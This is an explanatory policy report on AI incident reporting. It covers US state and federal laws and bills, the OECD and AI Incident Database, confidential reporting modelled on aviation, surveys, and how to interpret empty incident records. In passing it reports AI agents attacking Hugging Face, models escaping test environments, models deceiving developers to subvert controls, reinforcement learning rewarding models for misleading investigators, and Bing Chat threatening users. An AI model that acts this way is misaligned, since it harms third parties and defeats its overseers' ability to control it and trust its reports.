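### The threshold in California and New York

California's law, SB 53, covers much rarer events. Developers must report catastrophic harm, some security breaches and some losses of control, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was an early test of the law. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. The likely reason is that nobody was hurt. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says that New York has aligned some key definitions with California's. It quotes a New York definition under which unauthorised access to a model's weights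 (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for behavior that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This monitoring would let developers detect such attacks, but the state would still not hear about them unless it also lowered the reporting threshold.

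New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but that period starts only when the developer has determined that an incident occurred, according to the governor's memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer could investigate for a month before reaching that conclusion and still meet the deadline.

Members of the public can report incidents to New York too. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries could alert officials to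 dangerous agents before an incident.

However, the public can use this channel only for critical safety incidents. The law's obligations centre on catastrophic risk, which Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes as a risk of death or serious injury to 50 or more people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an algorithm could not use the channel. The attack on Hugging Face would probably also fall below New York's threshold.

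### Newer laws and bills

Illinois has adopted a framework similar to California's, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. Under a Utah bill, incident reports would have gone to a state office within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Keith (2026) reported in December, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that the bill's sponsor plans to reintroduce it.

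Two bills in the US Congress would treat the Hugging Face attack very differently. The FRONTIER Act would require reports within 72 hours, and three of its four triggers need no proof of harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls, and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), an essay cross-posted from the Canary Institute's blog, suggests that any escape from a test environment would count as loss of control. Its writer, who is not a lawyer, wants Congress to define the term so that this reading is certain.

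The AI Kill Switch Act would require incidents to be reported to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Based on the details in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill probably would not have covered the attack, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others.

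Neither bill had become law by the start of December. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from adding reporting duties for AI developers. A November outline from one of its sponsors would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Failures outside the largest developers

Laws that apply only to the most expensive models leave out most companies that use AI. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that a threshold based on computing power can't account for AI agents. They would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can control. Their article, from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, introduces a policy memo responding to New York's law.

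They are especially concerned about open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The model's developer might never see such an attack, so a reporting duty on the developer alone could miss it.

Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain. When the insurer's software misplaced urgent claims, for example, the insurer could have reported the delays and the supplier could have reported what had changed in the model. An official with both reports could connect the harm to its cause, which would improve attribution as well as disclosure. This would still depend on somebody at the insurer noticing the delays.

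The memo also identifies two problems that a wider duty would not solve. There are no agreed standards for incident reports or for the analysis that follows, so companies could describe the same failure in incompatible ways. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, can give models an incentive to mislead the people who test or investigate them. Matias and Zhang say that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this.

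### Open submissions, courts and regulators

In December 2026, the OECD was still developing an open submission process for AIM, according to its *Overview and methodology* page. The process would let people report harms that no newspaper has covered. It would close the gaps in disclosure and capture for anyone who knows that an AI system harmed them and is willing to say so.

The AIID's experience suggests that an open form is not enough. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the database's 657 incidents as of May 2024. The form offered no reward, and Agarwal and Nene suggest that privacy concerns may also discourage people. They recommend laws that require or encourage reporting in particular sectors.

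Open submissions would need more checking than news articles do. The OECD does not independently verify the articles AIM finds, but newspaper editors have usually checked them before publication. If the OECD also accepted submissions without verifying them, a competitor or an angry customer could add a false incident.

The OECD also plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. These are better evidence than most news stories, because a judge or regulator has examined the facts. Charlotin's list of fabricated citations shows how many cases such records can add. These records would mostly narrow the gaps in disclosure and capture, and sometimes in attribution, when a court establishes what the AI system did.

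Courts cannot rule on harms that nobody brings to them. Rulings and fines also arrive late, as in the Almendralejo case, so adding them as a source could create many more duplicates unless the OECD links each decision to the original incident.

### Confidential reporting on aviation's model

People inside a company may report a failure if they won't be punished for it. American aviation has a confidential channel for reporting near misses, and people who use it promptly usually receive immunity from discipline, which encourages disclosure. The National Transportation Safety Board separately investigates accidents and can demand evidence, which helps establish what caused them.

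*Congress moves at tech pace* recommends both parts for AI. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel open to developers and the public, but it would not let officials demand documents. They would have to rely on what developers volunteer, as readers of company press statements do now.

Immunity is also harder to apply to AI than to aviation. A regulator can suspend a pilot's licence, so a promise not to suspend it is valuable. An AI engineer usually has no such licence and is more likely to fear losing a job or breaking a confidentiality agreement, so protection from the employer matters more. SB 53 protects employees who report problems and the RAISE Act does not, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The FRONTIER Act as introduced did not protect them either.

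The United States created a similar investigative body for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. The board investigated a breach of Microsoft Exchange and identified its causes. But the board had no basis in statute, and the government dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating another breach. The essay concludes that Congress would have to establish an AI equivalent by law for it to last.

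### Burden, lawsuits and trivial reports

Technology companies object to the cost of complying with different rules in different states. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said at the panel Keith covered that these differences are especially hard on small businesses. Current reporting laws mostly avoid this problem because few small businesses train frontier models. The law firm Davis Polk says New York's office can also accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting. In the EU, a company can send an incomplete first report and add the rest later.

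The CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption, so the estimate provides almost no evidence about the cost of reporting incidents. The cost objection is stronger against a reporting duty on the whole supply chain, which would cover many small firms. Matias and Zhang propose shared infrastructure to make reporting cheaper, but they do not estimate what it would cost.

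Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them in court, and their lawyers could interpret "incident" as narrowly as possible. Confidentiality reduces this fear. The RAISE Act also gives individuals no right to sue under it, though a victim may still have grounds under another law. Mandatory reporting backed by fines seems more likely than a voluntary form to get companies that are still reluctant to report, provided that officials can find out when a company has failed to do so.

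A low threshold could flood an agency with trivial cases. The Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 cases in July, many of which may have done little damage. If each report took an official two hours, 300 a month would take about 600 hours, or the work of roughly four people. California avoided this by setting a high threshold, but that threshold leaves out the Hugging Face attack. An agency could instead accept short reports of minor failures and investigate only the most serious or unusual ones. *Trust but Verify* lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

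The most difficult trade-off is over secrecy. Companies are likely to be more candid in a confidential report, and a regulator can act on it without publishing anything. But engineers at other companies cannot learn from failures that are kept confidential, and outsiders cannot judge whether the regulator responded well. California's statute calls for an anonymised annual summary from 2027. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, even a brief description might identify the company, so officials may leave out the most useful details. Mengesha and colleagues do not expect current and forthcoming laws to add much to the public data.

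### Surveys and platform data

Reporting laws can't capture a gradual decline in students' reasoning, because no company has an event to report. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for diffuse and private harms, but these two sources suit different problems.

Surveys work best when a harm is fairly common and people know it has happened to them. Suppose that 2% of adults have been the subject of a sexual deepfake. A random survey of 2,000 people would find about 40 of them, giving an estimate of roughly 1.4% to 2.6%, or 3.5 to 6.5 million people in a country with 250 million adults. That range is wide, but it is far more informative than a few dozen news stories, and researchers can repeat the survey each year.

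The same survey would be almost useless for a rare harm. At a rate of 0.15%, it would find about three people who had talked to a chatbot about suicidal plans in the past week, and by chance it could easily find one or five. Some people would also be unwilling to tell a stranger. The company that runs the chatbot can search millions of conversations, which is how OpenAI produced its 0.15% figure.

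Company data, such as OpenAI's counts of worrying conversations, usually don't show what users do afterwards, while a survey can at least ask them. Neither method helps much when a rejected job applicant doesn't know that software made the decision. An auditor with access to the employer's records would have to compare how the algorithm treated different groups.

Surveys can also show where people use AI, and therefore whose data researchers need. A December 2025 survey cited by Mengesha and colleagues found that 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information, about twice the share in 2024. Around 72% of those users had used ChatGPT, and 15% had used a product from a healthcare provider. A reporting requirement for hospitals would therefore miss most of this use.

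To detect slow changes such as a decline in reasoning, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly, compare heavy users of AI with light ones, and check that the two groups did not differ at the start. Such a study could estimate the average effect on a group without identifying which people were harmed, so it would not produce a list of incidents for a database.

EU law and the accompanying code of practice already require some providers to monitor their systems after release, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither specifies how to analyse the data. Without a common method, two companies could publish figures that look comparable but measure different things. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly affect figures for rare events. If a company broadened its definition of a worrying conversation and the share of such conversations rose from 0.15%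 to 0.20%, the problem would appear to have grown by a third even if users' behaviour had not changed.

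## What does the absence of recorded incidents show?

Whether finding no cases in an incident database is evidence that there is no problem depends on how likely the database was to pick up a case if there was one. Suppose a minister asks her officials whether the software that landlords use to screen tenants treats applicants unfairly. The officials search the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's monitor (AIM), find no cases from their country, and tell her there is no sign of a problem. They may be right about the software, but they have treated missing data as an absence of harm, which Mengesha and colleagues list among four common problems with raw incident counts.

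### When an empty record is evidence

If n harms occur, and each independently has the same probability p of becoming an entry, the chance that none of them does is:

(1 − p)^n

If 100 harms occurred and each had a 5% chance of being reported, the chance of an empty record would be about 0.6%. Finding nothing would then be good evidence that there had been far fewer than 100 cases. If each had only a 0.1% chance of being reported, the chance of an empty record would be about 90%, so the officials would probably have found nothing whether or not the harms had occurred.

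| Reporting probability | Chance of an empty record after 100 harms | Harms needed to bring that chance down to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost zero | about 4 |
| 5% | 0.6% | about 58 |
| 1% | 37% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 90% | about 3,000 |

The last column, roughly three divided by the reporting probability, gives a quick estimate of how many harms could plausibly have gone unrecorded.

Suppose the officials start out thinking that 100 cases and no cases are equally likely. If the reporting probability is 5%, the empty search should lower their probability of 100 cases from 50% to about 0.6%. If the reporting probability is 0.1%, it should fall only to about 48%, so they have learned almost nothing from the search.

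The absence of recorded incidents is therefore strong evidence against frequent, conspicuous harms but weak evidence against hidden ones. A harm's visibility depends on its severity as well as on the technology. A fatal crash involving a driverless car is very hard to miss, but the AIID had entries for only about 0.4% of the automated-vehicle crashes on the US register in 2025. Most of the crashes on the register involved property damage. At that rate, there is about a two-thirds chance that the AIID would have no entry for any of 100 such crashes.

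The formula also assumes that the harms are recorded independently, which is often wrong. The officials might put the reporting probability at 5% because they think it is equally likely to be 10% or zero. It would be zero if no applicant could tell that software had made the decision. The chance of an empty record after 100 harms would then be about 50%, rather than the 0.6% the formula gives, because a single obstacle could have hidden every case. Before relying on an empty record, the officials should ask whether such an obstacle exists.

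### Would a disaster go unrecorded?

If an AI system suddenly caused hundreds of deaths, the event would almost certainly reach the news. The incident databases record no such event, which is good evidence that no disaster on that scale has been traced to AI.

The absence of recorded incidents is weaker evidence that AI has never contributed to a disaster. Suppose a chemical plant explodes after forecasting software wrongly predicts the pressure in a tank, and investigators blame the operator who trusted the prediction. Newspapers cover the explosion widely but don't mention AI, so there is no reason to include it in either database. Investigators are less likely to miss the software's role in a major disaster than in a minor accident, because they usually examine major disasters at length, but they can find it only if the plant kept adequate records.

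A clean record is also limited evidence about the future. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. They say this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. The chance of nine successes in a row is 39% if each launch has a one in ten chance of failing and 91% if each has a one in a hundred chance, so the record does little to distinguish a dangerous vehicle from a much safer one. The inference is weaker still for AI, because the record comes from systems that developers keep replacing with more capable ones.

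### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The wider debate about AI regulation includes a dispute over how much to read into an absence of recorded harm. Almost everyone in the debate claims to favour evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US regulators, notes that two administrations with sharply different views of regulation both issued directives that make evidence the foundation of policy. Participants in the debate disagree about what counts as evidence and what governments should do before they have enough of it.

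In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argue that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risks they address, because major legislation could otherwise do more harm than good. They wrote during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful models that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. They also point out that no solid evidence supported the computing thresholds in European and American rules.

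They want researchers to study marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Incident records call for caution here because an entry about a criminal who used a chatbot does not show that he would have failed without one.

Bommasani and his co-authors describe scientific understanding as "quite limited" and expect much riskier models in the near future. They do not argue that an absence of incidents shows AI is safe. They call for an early-warning system that includes reports of real-world harm, and propose a blueprint that matches possible developments, such as a dangerous capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a disaster is could still agree in advance on what to do if the warning signs appear.

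Some politicians and advisers have put the argument more bluntly. Casper and colleagues quote a letter to Newsom in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress said there was "little scientific evidence of harm" in the form of mass casualties from advanced models. They also quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics and technology, who called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem that really doesn't exist".

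These two claims have different weaknesses. Mass casualties are conspicuous, so the lack of recorded cases is good evidence that none had occurred. But SB 1047 was meant to prevent future disasters, and the past record is much weaker evidence about those. Discrimination is often hidden from its victims, so a lack of recorded cases would be weak evidence even about the past. In any case, some discrimination has been recorded, including Amazon's recruiting tool and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

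Casper and his co-authors take the opposing view, arguing that the evidence on AI is systematically skewed, so a government that acts only on existing evidence will neglect some problems. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Some harms are also harder to measure. A language model trained not to insult a demographic group, for example, may still associate that group with worse qualities in ways that are harder to detect. Researchers' backgrounds also influence what they study. Western work on fairness tends to focus on race and gender, and can overlook caste and religion in India.

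Lawyers commonly advise companies against writing down dangers, because an engineer's email about a design fault can later be used against the company in court. A company may therefore have no documents about a failure that several of its staff remember.

Casper and his co-authors base their remedy on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, while process rules govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and monitoring after release.

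This is a persuasive answer to anyone who opposes reporting duties because too few incidents have been reported. It is less persuasive on cost. Casper and his co-authors call the downside of registering large models practically negligible. That may be true of some extra paperwork, but independent risk assessments are more expensive. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed to the most burdensome measures, which is little evidence that smaller firms could afford them. Skewed evidence can also make some harms look larger than they are, since news coverage can exaggerate the relative importance of a novel or dramatic harm as well as hide a dull one.

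Casper and his co-authors also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of scientific doubt to delay regulation. The comparison shows that people can abuse such calls, though it doesn't show that any particular call is dishonest. Tobacco companies were contesting research that already existed, so their history is a better argument for independent access to companies' information than for acting without evidence.

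They criticise the 2024 essay for not listing the industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors. In October of that year, a note was added saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers should know about such interests, but they still have to judge the argument on its merits.

The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that evidence includes predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive damage. They also recommend a system for reporting harm after release. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani says policy should speed up the production of evidence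 so that a lack of it does not paralyse governments.

The nuclear comparison is limited because physicists could calculate what a bomb would do, but nobody has an equally reliable theory of how a new AI model will behave. According to the California report, some experts looking at the same partial evidence on risks such as loss of control expect harm across society within months, while others expect it only after decades. Both sides support gathering more evidence, so the main remaining disagreement is how much a government needs before it restricts developers.

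### Hidden harm needs its own evidence

People who know that incidents are underreported can make the opposite mistake and assume that a large number must be hidden. If a database has three cases of some harm, a reporting probability of 5% implies about 60 cases and one of 0.1% implies about 3,000. Someone who doesn't know the probability can get almost any total, depending on the value they assume. If the database has no cases, the calculation gives zero for any value.

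An empty record also can't show that a harm exists. If there were no harms, the record would certainly be empty, provided it contained no false entries. Any harms would make an empty record less likely or leave its probability unchanged. An empty search should therefore either lower the officials' confidence that tenants are suffering or leave it the same.

Campaign groups and software suppliers both have an incentive to pick a reporting probability that suits them. People from campaign groups told Mengesha and colleagues that evidence of increasing harm would make their advocacy much more persuasive, while a software supplier would rather cite the lack of recorded incidents.

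A claim of hidden harm therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the press. The officials could send landlords matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name or postcode, or have an auditor compare the software's decisions with tenants' later payment records. OpenAI's figures on conversations about suicide are this kind of evidence because they come from the conversations themselves, though any estimate based on them is uncertain.

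Laboratory tests can also show that a harm is plausible. If a screening model gives lower scores to otherwise identical applicants from one district, it could treat real people unfairly. To estimate how many people are affected, the officials would still need to know how many landlords use the model and how often its score changes the decision.

### Are the counts a lower bound?

A more modest defence of the databases is that their counts give a lower bound on harm. Mengesha and colleagues apply this bound in their simulation by excluding any level of harm below the recorded total. They acknowledge that the exclusion usually has little effect at current reporting levels. Their interviews suggest that people in government would still find a lower bound useful for risk assessments.

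Duplicate entries can push a count above the true number of harms, so that it is no longer a lower bound. This happens when the reporting probability times the average number of entries per recorded harm exceeds one. In the earlier invented example, the conspicuous harms passed that point with three entries per recorded case, while the hidden harms would need more than 500. The count is therefore safest as a lower bound for hidden harms, but it is so low for them that we can learn almost nothing from it about their true number.

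The AIID includes allegations and near misses, so it can have more entries than actual harms recorded. Fifty entries, for example, could cover 40 harms, five near misses and five claims that later turn out to be false. Without checking each case, a researcher can only say that the database recorded 50 harms, near misses or allegations.

The bound fails most badly when someone takes a total from an entry that describes a general pattern. The AIID's total of at least 10,014 chatbot self-harm cases for 2025 came almost entirely from two such entries. One covered OpenAI's statement on suicidal thinking among its users, which gave the number of people at risk but not the number who had received a harmful response. OpenAI also has users worldwide, while the researchers were asking about the United States.

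The AIID has only six individual cases for that year, and AIM's three cases involve four people. Some people may be in both databases, so adding the two totals could count them twice. A defensible lower bound is about six people, assuming the chatbots played the part that news reports and lawsuits attribute to them.

Six recorded incidents are enough to refute a claim that such harm never happens, but they are almost no help in judging its scale, which the researchers estimated at millions of undesired responses.

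### Learning from cases without counting them

The records can also be useful for purposes other than measuring how common a harm is. Richards and colleagues treat AIID incidents as case histories and compare similar ones to see which led to a response. A single well-documented case can show how a school, company or court behaved, even if thousands of similar cases went unrecorded.

One might expect more responses when everyone knows which company is responsible. The researchers found the reverse:

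| Who was responsible | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with tagged responses |
|---|---|---|
| The same known organisation developed and deployed the system | 45% | 33% |
| Neither the developer nor the deployer was known | 9.4% | 29% |

Most of the incidents in the second row involved deepfakes, and the responses tended to come from victims, parents and lawmakers. Richards and her co-authors suggest that people demanded action because they had no other recourse. After fake nude images of students circulated at a New Jersey high school, one of the girls started a charity and met lawmakers in Washington with her mother. The state promised new legislation, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill on such images. The US Justice Department said that existing law covered sexual images of minors made with AI, but it could not point to a prosecution. The case shows what victims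 could expect from the law at the time, but not how many schools have had the same problem.

In seven incidents with tagged responses, a company had developed and deployed the system that harmed its users. Authorities held the company to account in three of them, by means that included existing trade or data protection law. The other responses were mostly insubstantial. Seven cases are too few to generalize from, but they fit the researchers' view that bad publicity alone may not be enough to make a powerful company respond properly.

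Comparing similar incidents can also show changes in whom people blame. Earlier research found that people often blamed the human operator when an automated vehicle crashed. In several cases where a Tesla using Autopilot hit a parked emergency vehicle, journalists instead asked why the company was allowed to sell the system.

Richards and her co-authors also try to learn from missing responses. They found few responses to incidents in which government bodies had used AI from a known developer, even though some of the harms were as serious as wrongful arrest. One of the few involved changes to the Detroit police's use of facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. They worry that people may come to accept harms that nobody challenges.

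The lack of a tagged response in the AIID needs the same care as the officials' empty search, because a response appears there only if someone submits it and an editor tags it. Editors began tagging responses in 2023, just as deepfakes were becoming common, which may partly explain why incidents with no known developer or deployer have so many tagged responses. Missing responses are much easier to check for than unrecorded harms, because each incident has a date and often a named organisation. A researcher could search court records, local newspapers and the organisations' own websites for responses to the incidents that have none tagged.
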